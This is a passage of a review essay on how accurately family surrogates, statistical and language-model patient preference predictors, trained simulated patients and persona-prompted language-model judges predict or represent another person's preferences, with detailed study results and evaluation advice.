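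*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong life. In one scenario, quoted in the same authors' *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with little prospect of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops.

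Surrogates whom patients chose were no more accurate than those the law would appoint. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were also no more accurate than those who hadn't, which seems to contradict the large improvement in couples who asked. The couples may have improved because they discussed the same statements that researchers tested them on minutes later, whereas a family conversation about not wanting to be a burden doesn't settle whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia. Some individual studies did find that discussion helped. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review focused on cognitive impairment, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The review's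 median agreement is 71%, close to the older figure, and the middle half of its results lie between 64% and 75%.

Any such percentage depends on how lopsided the patients' answers are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compares the answers of 200 pairs of patients and relatives. They agreed 96% of the time about a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a relative who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. For a procedure to remove the clot, agreement was 87%, while always saying no would have been right 90.5% of the time. Relatives identified two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. In both cases, relatives would have been right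 more often if they had always given the most common answer, but they would then have been wrong about every patient who wanted something else.

In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) picked one member at random from each of 64 Swiss families to act as the patient. The patient imagined eight states of health, including kidney failure, a brain tumour and coma, and said whether they would want treatment for each of three life-threatening complications in each state. The relatives predicted these 24 answers, first alone and then together. Relatives whom the patient would have chosen to decide for them were right 68% of the time, relatives whom the law would have chosen 70%, families after discussion 71% and families voting by majority 72%. A family member picked at random would have been right 67% of the time. None of these differences is reliable, so it hardly mattered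 which relative answered or whether they conferred.

Accuracy depended much more on the scenario. When more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, predictions were right about 85% of the time. When more than two-thirds refused it, accuracy was about 70%, only slightly above the two-thirds guaranteed by always predicting refusal. When patients were more evenly split, accuracy fell to about 60%.

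The gap between 85% and 70% suggests that relatives lean towards treatment, and Frey and colleagues checked this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general lean towards one answer. Let H be the share of treatment-wanting patients for whom the relative says "treat", and F the share of refusing patients for whom the relative says the same. With z converting a share into its position on a normal curve,

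d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′, which is unrelated to the d above, measures discrimination, and a negative c means a lean towards treatment. For example, if H is 80% and F is 45%, d′ is 0.97 and c is −0.36, so this relative can tell the patients apart to some extent but says "treat" too readily. Frey and colleagues found positive discrimination for every method, and a lean towards treatment for all except the family vote. The vote was an exception partly because they counted ties as refusals. If they had counted ties as treatment, its accuracy would have dropped to 64%. On the divided scenarios, only families who discussed or voted did clearly better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* rates surrogates in general no better than chance. On this evidence, that is too harsh for surrogates in general but about right for a single relative judging a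 divided scenario.

Relatives may lean towards treatment because they mispredict what the patient would want, or because they don't act on their own prediction. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in Britain whether to accept a burdensome treatment as its chance of success fell from 90% to 10%. Without treatment, the patient would die. If treatment failed, the patient would be left bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other. Participants chose for themselves, then, in random order, chose on behalf of their partner and predicted the partner's own choice. Their predictions differed from their own choices by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But when they chose for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of success 4.8 points lower than they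 predicted the partner would accept.

The first of those results looks like projection, but Batteux and colleagues did not question the partners, so it could also mean that the couples think alike. The second is harder to explain away because it compares two answers from the same person. People knowingly chose more treatment than they thought their partner would want. Earlier interviews may explain why, since surrogates felt responsible for keeping the patient alive and did not want to lose them. Asking people what they would choose for someone is therefore different from asking what that person would choose, and only the second question calls for a proxy judgment.

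### Predicting a patient from other patients

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a general rule that isn't tailored to the patient might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one in 2007. Surveys had found that most Americans don't want life-saving treatment if it would leave them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. In one national poll, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many do want treatment, though, if there is even a 1% chance of an acceptable outcome. The rule combined these findings by predicting that any patient would want life-saving treatment if the chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate was at least 1%, and would otherwise refuse it.

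The generic rule was right 78.5% of the time on the scenarios from the 2006 review that had enough detail to apply it, and family surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Many scenarios described the outlook only in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide which side of the 1% line each fell on. The scenarios were also easier than the rest of the review, which is why surrogates scored 78% instead of 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues think it helped that many concerned the patient's current health, or familiar things like coma and resuscitation. Relatives may still have known something particular about the patient, because they could have correctly predicted some unusual wishes but lost the advantage by imagining others. Frey and colleagues mention another comparison with a similar result, 74% for surrogates and 75% for a statistical rule.

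In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn how these characteristics relate to treatment preferences. A doctor would then enter an unconscious patient's details and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. If 90% of older, highly educated men of the patient's background said they would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence that he would refuse them too.

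More than a decade passed before anyone tested a machine-learning version. Starke and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third on richer data about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more useful than the 70.6% figure, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The 70.6% figure covers a single decision, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the models would be across the range of choices that relatives face.

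### Predicting a patient from the patient's own words

Some critics argued that even if the 2014 proposal led to correct guesses, treating someone as a typical 70-year-old Catholic widow would not respect her as an individual. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* to fine-tune a large language model, meaning train it further, on material by or about the one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and interviews. This would create a digital twin for medical decisions. In April 2026, most of the same group wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not yet completed or formally tested one.

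The closest tests of a language model use a patient's earlier choices instead of the patient's writing. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed 28 of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments to OpenAI's GPT-4. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 then predicted 20 further choices by the same patient and got 70.5% right. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five earlier choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), by the same researchers, tested GPT-4 on decisions about accepting a donor kidney. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time with one earlier choice by the patient and 80.0% with five.

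Both studies used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' responses. In the kidney study, they used a statistical model of those responses to generate the choices, so GPT-4's task was partly to recover the pattern in that model. Four more choices by the same kidney patient added only 4.5 points, which suggests that much of the 80% came from things almost any patient would want, such as a kidney that works for longer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better or worse.

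One of the main disputes is whether a fine-tuned model would predict the individual at all. Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, warned that the model could fall back on whatever view is most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on technical choices, such as how many of the model's layers fine-tuning adjusts and how often it repeats the data, and that someone should build one and test it. That is a fair reply, but an average score could hide the problem, so the test has to include patients with minority wishes, like the five who refused the clot-dissolving drug.

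The proposal is most promising when a patient has made relevant remarks, but they are scattered over thousands of messages that no relative has seen or would remember. If John wrote plainly in an email that he never wants to live in the condition his friend's father was in, his family can read the email. If he never wrote anything of the sort, the model has to work from his views on unrelated subjects, such as football and parking. Several critics add that people show an edited version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues accept this and suggest interviews and questionnaires as alternative sources. They note that people also polish their answers when they discuss future care with a doctor or their family.

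Starke and Jox's more basic objection is that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasons behind a wish, and that a language model can't understand them. Earp and colleagues doubt that this understanding is necessary. A family that knows its grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma can respect his wish without knowing exactly why he holds it. They add that a model could point to an email that supports its prediction, and people could judge whether it is a good reason.

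Some patients never had a wish to predict, and their answers to a researcher's question about dialysis during a coma may have been non-attitudes, given without a real opinion behind them. Wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could have predicted. Earp and colleagues reply that living wills and relatives' judgments have the same problem, and that a predictor should only have to beat the available alternatives. That is a fair standard, but it doesn't settle what a predictor should report when a patient has no wish. A doctor would want to know whether a probability of 50% meant that the patient was torn, that the patient had never thought about the question, or that the model had too little information about someone with firm views.

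Many people care who makes treatment decisions for them when they can't. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online, and 50 more in retirement homes, to rank six ways of making these decisions. Both groups ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, family discussion second, family voting third and a statistical rule last. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78 of 180 people said they would prefer to share responsibility for treatment decisions with a loved one even while they were conscious.

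If a woman's firmest wish is for her daughter to decide, the daughter can honour it and still choose a treatment that her mother would have refused. An accuracy study would record that choice as an error. Advocates of prediction have mostly made concessions on this point. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a statistical prediction, and Earp and colleagues want their predictor to advise families in most cases, not replace them. A family known to favour treatment might benefit from hearing that most similar patients refuse it. If a patient has no family or friends to consult, a predictor, even a mediocre one, could be the only source of information about what the patient wanted.

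### Relatives as a yardstick for models

Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. Its 70.5% is close to the surrogates' 68%, but the 68% is an average over a particular collection of scenarios. A model that scored 70% would be 15 points worse than Frey's families on the cases where most patients wanted treatment, and 10 points better on the cases where patients were divided. On the clot-dissolving drug, it would do far worse than someone who always said yes. An evaluator who uses the 68% as a human benchmark therefore needs the generic baseline for both sets of questions.

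GPT-4 and the relatives also had different information. GPT-4 had 28 of the patient's previous answers to questions of exactly the same form. No relative in the surrogate studies had anything like that. The couples who could ask each other about half of their statements are a closer parallel. But a wife has memories that no profile contains, such as how her husband reacted when his father was dying. People who have only the written profile, such as crowd workers predicting a stranger's survey answers, are a fairer comparison with a model. Trained actors who portray patients are another kind of stand-in.

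A family's score is most useful when the family and the model answer the same questions about the same person, as the partners did in the Swiss study. The evaluator can then also see whether they make the same mistakes. If the driver's wife and a model each pick his favourite answer 70% of the time but make mistakes on different pairs, the pairs they disagree on are the ones worth asking him about.

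## How reliable simulated patients are

An actor who plays a patient for medical students has more in common with a language model judging someone's preferences than that person's wife or daughter does. The actor has never met the patient, and nearly everything she knows comes from a written case. Unlike most relatives, she is also trained and has her work checked. *Simulated patient's feedback to improve communication skills of clerkship students* traces the terms "simulated patient" and "standardised patient" to the American neurologist Howard Barrows in the 1960s. Medical schools around the world now use such actors to test students.

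A simulated patient may be called reliable because she plays the case correctly every time, because her scores match a doctor's, or because she reacts as a real patient would. Most studies look at how accurately actors play the case or how closely their scores match doctors' scores. Few have compared actors' reactions with those of real patients, although that comparison matters most for a proxy judge.

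### From a written case to a score

*Training and Validation of Incognito Standardized Patients for Assessing Oncology Fellows' Performance* (Shirazi, Emami and Yakhforoshha, 2021) describes how actors learned to play patients for a test of how trainee cancer specialists in Tehran break bad news. Oncologists and education specialists wrote four cases, each covering the patient's social background, habits, symptoms, medical and family history, examination findings and test results. Eight experienced actors then trained for three days. They studied the cases, watched films of doctors breaking bad news, rehearsed in front of trainers and each other, and practised filling in the scoring form. They also visited an outpatient cancer clinic and met real patients. A week later, experts scored each performance on ten points, five about speech and five about non-verbal expression, and an actor needed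 90% to pass. Weekly meetings during the study dealt with mistakes.

A case also has to specify what the actor should reveal only if asked. In one case from *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014), a man in his forties has chest pain from acid reflux and fears a heart attack. He starts by describing his worry in an anxious voice. He mentions his diet, weight and past illnesses only if the candidate asks, because the exam tests whether the candidate thinks to ask. After nine minutes, he asks the candidate questions.

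Candidates usually meet these actors in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where they move between rooms, called stations, and do a different task in each. *Students' performance in the different clinical skills assessed in OSCE* lists what staff prepare for a station: instructions for the candidate, notes for the examiner, an equipment list, the actor's scenario and a marking schedule. Staff try the station out before the exam.

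Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, studied an exam station in Florida where first-year doctors explained discharge instructions to a Spanish-speaking patient with an infected surgical wound. The patient's companion spoke both languages, but the doctor was supposed to use a telephone interpreter. Stations in the exam lasted 8 to 13 minutes, and the actors then had a few minutes to fill in 30 items at a computer. Most items were about whether something had happened, such as whether the doctor had warned the patient not to drive after taking the painkiller. Seven were matters of opinion, such as whether the doctor had listened carefully.

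### Playing the case correctly

Baig and colleagues checked how closely actors playing patients followed their scripts in a real exam that helped decide which foreign-trained doctors could take training posts in Alberta, Canada. So many candidates took the exam that the organisers ran four parallel versions and trained four actors for each station. Two doctors watched recordings of six consultations per actor and compared them with the script. Their assessments agreed well (Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.89).

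The actors differed most in an emergency case, a young woman with abdominal pain from an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb). Four actors played her at one site and two at another. The table shows how many of each actor's six consultations got an unqualified yes from the doctors.

| What the doctors looked for | Script | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 | Actor 5 | Actor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
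| Right tone of voice for the main complaint | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Screamed when the doctor released deep pressure | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Face looked pale | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Abdomen looked swollen | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Described the complaint further without being asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gave gynaecological history without being asked | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

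Candidates who met actor 3 saw a swollen abdomen and heard the history without having to ask, while those who met actor 1 saw no swelling and usually had to ask for the history. The same trainer had prepared both actors from the same script. Actor 3 was wrong on three rows of the table, even though she was perfectly consistent on every row.

Baig and colleagues acknowledge that camera angles made some signs hard to judge. Other cases went better, including one in which a daughter worries about her father's memory. In all 24 consultations, the four actors looked worried but composed and cried once or twice during silences, but one of them never had the right facial expression when answering questions about the father's memory.

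Actors generally reproduce words better than physical signs. Baig and colleagues cite earlier work by Robyn Tamblyn and others in which portrayals were 93.4% accurate overall, but only 79.4% for physical examination findings. In that earlier work, accuracy was lowest at the start of the day, improved by the fourth to sixth performance and later declined. Baig and colleagues found no such effect.

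Actors can average 93% accuracy and still give many faulty performances. *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989) reviewed 839 consultations and found that only 13 of 89 actors reproduced their case accurately. If a case has 20 important features and an actor gets each one right 93.4% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless performance is 0.934²⁰, or about 26%.

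The Tehran actors did much better, averaging 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 3. When they repeated a role, 89% of the item scores stayed the same. But experts scored them in arranged performances soon after training, whereas the Alberta recordings came from the exam itself, and an actor who passes a check beforehand may not keep to the script later.

### Scores from actors and scores from doctors

Scoring is a separate skill from acting, so an actor can play the case well and still score the candidate badly. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* (Yousuf and Yousuf, 2019), 32 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology in Karachi completed six communication stations. An actor, a specialist in the field and a faculty member from another field scored every station on the same form. In a three-hour preparation session beforehand, each actor performed a scenario while the other five scored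 it, and the group then discussed the scores.

The actors' scores correlated with the specialists' at 0.84, as strongly as the two faculty groups' scores correlated with each other. But the actors gave an average score of 65.2, while the specialists gave 49.2. The actors could help rank the trainees, but a pass mark chosen for the specialists' scores would be far too low if actors did the marking.

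Agreement was weaker in *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006), where 52 Canadian students performed physical examinations. Actors gave an average of 90.4% and doctors gave 82.2%, and the correlation between their scores was 0.4. The actors scored examinations of the knee and spleen, while the doctors scored six other stations, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Only the doctors' scores predicted results on a later written exam. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that actors can't tell a student who understands an examination from one who only goes through the steps. The actors' average is also less dependable because it covered only two stations.

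In the Florida exam, observers later scored recordings of all 93 consultations with the same 30 items. Actors gave significantly more credit than observers on 21 items and significantly less on one. The gap was large even for plain facts. Actors credited 67% of the young doctors with telling the patient to keep using a nicotine patch, while observers credited 16%. The observers could watch the recording, but the actors scored from memory after playing a part, so the study can't show whether the actors were generous or forgetful. Yousuf and Yousuf cite a Californian study in which actors' records were 94% to 96% accurate, and the mistakes more often gave undeserved credit than withheld deserved credit.

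Shirazi and colleagues again report one of the best results. Each of the eight actors played the role with three oncologists and scored them, and other oncologists scored the same conversations. The average kappa was 0.82, but it ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 across actors.

### Why communication takes more stations to measure

Clear wording removes more disagreement from checklists than from empathy ratings. A recording can settle whether a checklist item such as "told the patient not to drive" was met, but to rate "expressed understanding of the patient's emotions," raters have to decide what counts as understanding and how much is enough. Raters can still disagree about a clearly worded checklist item, as the nicotine patch example shows, because they have to notice and remember the event.

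How well a candidate communicates also depends on the situation. Someone who reassures a man with chest pain may be clumsy with a teenager who wants contraception. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* measured the sources of variation in communication scores. Only 5.4% of the variation came from consistent differences between candidates across all cases, while 45% came from candidates doing relatively well on some cases and badly on others. Because different actors played different cases, part of that 45% may reflect differences in the actors' tastes.

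*A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. It used Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when scores on different parts of a test rise and fall together and reaches 1 when they do so perfectly. The average was 0.78 across items within a station and 0.66 across stations. Interpersonal skills were scored more reliably than clinical skills within a station, but less reliably across stations. One likely reason is the halo effect, in which a rater who likes a candidate marks every item up. The item scores then rise together because they all reflect the same impression, which may not carry over to the next station.

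Adding stations makes exam scores more reliable, and Brannick and colleagues also recommend having two examiners at each. The formula for averaging several raters can also be applied to stations. It predicts that an exam with a reliability of 0.66 needs about twice as many stations to reach 0.80, and nearly five times as many to reach 0.90. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of dental exams, cites an estimate of about 12 stations for a dependable score. This is only a rough guide, because the number depends on the skill, the raters and the reliability required.

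### Actors in real clinics

Unannounced simulated patients make appointments with practising doctors, who have usually agreed to take part but don't know which patient is the actor. Researchers can then see what doctors do on an ordinary working day, whereas students in an exam know that they are performing. Each doctor also meets the same patient, which makes comparisons fairer than if one doctor's patients were sicker or harder to please.

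The method depends on the doctor not spotting the actor, and clinic staff who help with the arrangements could reveal who the actor is. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) covers 128 articles, of which 62% reported using some measure of reliability or fidelity. Forty-eight of the articles, more than a third, gave no information about whether doctors had detected the actors.

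### Comparing actors with real patients

The most informative comparison comes from unannounced visits to doctors around Rochester, New York. In *Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients*, Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) sent two actors to nearly all of 100 primary care doctors. One actor played a patient with typical heartburn, and the other played a patient with vague chest pain and several unexplained symptoms. After the visit, each actor answered five questions, including whether the doctor had offered options and encouraged questions. Real patients of 96 of the doctors answered the same questions in the waiting room.

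| | Real patients | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, on a scale from 5 to 25 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Ratings per doctor | about 49 | 2 |
| Reliability of a single rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of the doctor's average | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Ratings needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 120 | 14 |

One actor's rating therefore reveals much more about how doctors differ than one patient's rating does. Yet the actors and patients ranked the doctors quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.28. Fiscella and colleagues estimate that the ordinary correlation, 0.30, would rise to 0.47 if both sets of ratings were perfectly reliable. Even then, the two sets would share only 22% of their variance.

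The actors and patients had good reasons to disagree. Just over half of the patients had been with their doctor for more than five years, and people who dislike a doctor tend to leave. The actors saw each doctor once but could compare them with many others. Patients also gave a general opinion before their appointment, while actors rated the visit they had just had. To check whether this timing mattered, Fiscella and colleagues used another questionnaire after visits to 57 of the doctors. The correlation between actors and patients was still only 0.26, so timing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

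The few other direct comparisons are smaller. Fiscella and colleagues mention a 1994 study of 26 trainee doctors in Canada, which found a corrected correlation of 0.51. *A comparison of the scorings of real and standardized patients* (Rezaei and Mehrabani, 2014) compares 93 ratings from real patients with 90 from actors for 80 doctors in Shiraz, Iran. It reports that real patients scored communication higher, 59% against 17%, but doesn't clearly explain what the percentages measure.

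None of these studies had an actor and a patient rate the same consultation, which video makes possible. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which people watched recorded consultations and imagined being the patient. On a scale from 1 to 6, the viewers gave an average of 4.0 and the patients 5.8. The two sets of ratings were correlated once the analysis allowed for the patients' scores being bunched near the top. The viewers had no acting role or training, so the result shows how well people do by imagination alone, as with the couples who imagined a day in their partner's life.

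Real patients' ratings may not match how they privately feel. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, patients and trained observers broadly agreed about good consultations with family doctors, but when the observers thought communication was poor, patients' ratings ranged from "poor" to "very good". Some patients may be reluctant to criticise their doctor, so the Rochester patients' 22.0 could partly reflect politeness. If it does, an actor who predicted their private feelings perfectly would still get lower agreement with what they wrote. Fiscella and colleagues also compared averages for each doctor, so even a very high correlation wouldn't have shown that an actor can predict how one particular patient feels.

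### Consistent portrayal and faithful representation

In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation* (Gude, Grimstad and colleagues, 2015), four professional actresses in Norway learned to play a 43-year-old woman who has found blood on toilet paper and fears she has bowel cancer, which her mother died of. A theatre instructor trained them together for a day. After each of 62 consultations with young doctors, the actress rated her satisfaction as if she were a real patient. The ratings did not differ significantly between the four actresses.

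Gude and colleagues split the actresses' ratings and an observer's scores into higher and lower halves. The rating and the score fell in the same half in 45 of the 62 consultations (73%, kappa 0.45). In eight consultations the actress was satisfied but the observer was not, and the doctors in those consultations stood out for relieving her fear of cancer.

That fear was in the script, so the actresses were responding to what they had learned. A real woman with the same symptom might care more about getting a test quickly, or might not believe a reassuring doctor. Gude and colleagues deliberately didn't train the actresses in scoring, to keep their experience close to a patient's, but they acknowledge that real patients might rate a consultation differently. The ratings are third-party labels with no target person to check them against, because the woman in the script doesn't exist.

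Playing the role can change the rating. In *Perspective matters*, simulated patients rated consultations immediately afterwards and again from video four months later. They gave much better scores for plain language and attentive listening when they watched the video. Two of them, one who had played a very angry patient and another who had played a patient stressed by her job, had rated everything lower straight after the performance. Acting may have brought them closer to how such patients feel, but the study had no real patients who could confirm this.

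The difference between consistency and representation is easy to write down. Let an actor's rating be a = s + e, where s is the reaction that the script and training produce on average and e is the variation from one performance to the next. If p is the real patient's rating, the actor's error is

a − p = (s − p) + e

Rehearsal, monitoring and averaging over several actors all reduce e, but they don't change s − p. To reduce that, someone has to compare the script with real patients and correct it. Suppose ten actors learn to play the retired bus driver from his one-page profile. All ten may complain about long answers, in the same tone and at the same moment. If he actually likes a long answer when he is about to spend money on jewellery, all ten are wrong about the necklace, and the mistake looks like a real result because they agree.

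### Safeguards a model judge could use

Medical schools have spent decades making actors consistent, and some of their methods would suit model judges, including language models that play patients or customers. The simplest is to write the case out properly. An evaluator can keep the profile the same for every question and state which facts the judge may use and what it should do when the profile lacks the answer. A model with no information about the driver's taste in jewellery has to improvise, like an actor who gets an unexpected question. Allowing the judge to answer "not in the profile" would show the evaluator where this happens.

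To check portrayal, someone would compare the judge's answers and stated reasons with each item in the profile. For example, they might give the driver a university degree or fail to reflect his preference for short answers. Counting errors separately for each item is better than using an overall accuracy score, which would have hidden the swollen abdomen that only one actor produced. The checks should continue after the judge goes into use, because its developer may update the model or an evaluator may change the prompt.

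An evaluator can easily repeat a trial with a language model by asking the same question several times, reversing the order of the two answers and trying different wordings. If the verdict changes, it depends on something other than the driver's tastes. But the judge may also give the same wrong verdict every time, like actor 3, who made the same mistakes in all six consultations.

Using several raters also helps, particularly different models with different prompts. But models trained on similar text may share assumptions about what a 61-year-old former bus driver likes, and averaging their answers would preserve those assumptions. The Karachi actors all gave trainees higher scores on average than the specialists did, despite agreeing closely about the ranking, and the researchers noticed only because specialists had scored the same trainees. A model's judgments of the driver's preferences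 can be checked in a similar way, against the driver's own answers.

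## Asking a model which answer a user would prefer

To check a model's judgment against the driver's own choices, an evaluator needs his profile, a question, two replies, a prompt and a record of which reply he chose. Researchers differ most in how they obtain that record, and some of the highest accuracy figures come from studies in which no user chose between the replies.

### From profile to verdict

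The instruction in the necklace example comes from Dong and colleagues. In their full prompt for the PRISM conversations, the model also has to state its certainty from 1 to 100. A certainty of 20 or less means the profile contains weak or indirect hints, and one above 80 means it contains direct and explicit evidence. The driver's remark that an AI should answer and then stop might justify a number above 80 for the short necklace answer, but his age and marriage would not.

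Models sometimes favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, so a careful evaluator asks about each pair in both orders and records no verdict if the judge picks the same position both times. Dong and colleagues instead asked once per pair, with the replies in random order, which takes half as many queries. Over many pairs, random ordering keeps position from systematically raising or lowering the score, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on position. Suppose a judge decides 80 of 100 pairs on their content, gets 60 of those right, and picks whichever reply comes first in the other 20. With random ordering it scores about 70%, because it gets about half of those 20 right by chance. Asking in both orders would show that position decided 20 pairs and that the judge was right on 75% of the rest.

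Dong and colleagues also removed replies that the judging model had written, because models tend to favour their own text. They removed refusals too, which all kinds of people usually dislike. If a model declined to judge or ignored the required format, they asked it up to four more times.

The last step is to compare the verdict with the first-person label. On PRISM, the label is the reply that the participant rated higher. Dong and colleagues counted ratings within 10 points of each other as ties and excluded those pairs from their main test, so the accuracy figures only cover pairs on which the participant had a fairly clear preference. In another test, they included the ties and let the models declare them, but the models rarely did, so a user with no preference would usually be assigned one anyway.

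### The 2024 test

Dong and colleagues ran this procedure on four datasets. Random guessing would score 50% on all four. The best of their four models was the one they call GPT-4, which was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to the paper's appendix.

| Dataset | What the model had to work out | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two texts the person wrote | 94.6% |
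| PRISM | Which chatbot reply the person rated higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two answers the person gave to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news article the person wrote | 59.1% |
| Average | | 72.5% |

Only the PRISM row is the necklace task. Without the Reddit posts, the average falls to 65.1%. Dong and colleagues doubt that the Reddit task measures personalisation at all, because one text often restates the profile. If the profile mentions outdoor activities and one text says "I love hiking", the model only has to match them. The essays, by contrast, were hard because the articles were mostly upsetting and different people reacted to them in similar ways.

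For the survey task, the researchers took one two-option question from each of 15 topics, along with about 200 Americans' answers to each question. They gave 300 of these cases to 30 crowd workers, who read the same profiles and instructions as GPT-4. Three workers judged each case, and their majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, a difference of three cases.

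Both results are poor. Individual workers were right 59.6% of the time, and two workers who read the same profile agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This low agreement may mean that the profiles reveal little about which answer a user would prefer.

### What the profile added

Dong and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on persona sparsity, the shortage of relevant facts in a profile. To test this, they reduced the profiles, first to education, location and ethnicity, and then to religion alone. They report the results separately for confident and unconfident verdicts, and combining the two groups gives the overall accuracy.

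| Information given to the model | GPT-4, PRISM | Command R+, PRISM | GPT-4, survey | Command R+, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 72.7% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 67.1% | 58.8% | 54.6% |

On the PRISM conversations, GPT-4 did exactly as well when given only a participant's religion as when given all nine facts in the profile. Command R+, a model from Cohere, gained 4.8 points from the full profile. On the survey questions, the full profile raised GPT-4's score by 4.6 points and Command R+'s by 7.1.

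The paper also compares the full profile with no profile at all. Accuracy without one was 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on the survey and 49.8% on the essays, so the profile appears to add 4.3, 6.0 and 9.3 percentage points. These figures may be unreliable because the caption attributes them to Command R+, while the full-profile column repeats GPT-4's scores from the main results. Religion alone also seems unlikely to have raised GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM from 68.5% to 72.7%. Some of that difference may come from chance or prompt changes.

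Whichever comparison one uses, most of the 72.8% on PRISM has little to do with the participant. Dong and colleagues explain that the two replies often differed so much in quality that the preferred one was obvious to any reader. A generic baseline also gets those pairs right.

The models may have lacked enough information about each person, or they may have failed to use what they had. Dong and colleagues gave the models only demographic facts about the PRISM participants, such as age, employment and marital status, and left out the participants' own statements of values and instructions for an AI. The driver's remark about short answers, the most useful line on his page, would have been missing. This supports Dong and colleagues' explanation that the profiles were too thin. The survey results are harder to interpret, because the full profile included political party and ideology, yet these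 and the other extra facts improved GPT-4's accuracy by only about two points over education, location and ethnicity alone.

A statistical model trained on other respondents' answers would help to explain why the language model reached only 64%. If the statistical model also reached only 64% from the same facts, the problem would be too little information in the profile. If it reached 75%, the language model would be failing to use information it already had.

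### Filtering by stated confidence

If a model reports low certainty when a user's profile is too thin, an evaluator can discard those guesses and keep the rest. Dong and colleagues set the cut-off at a stated certainty of 80. On the survey questions, only 16% of cases passed the cut-off. GPT-4 was right in 385 of those 480 cases (80%) and in 60% of the others. On PRISM, 12% passed, and GPT-4 was right in 90% of them.

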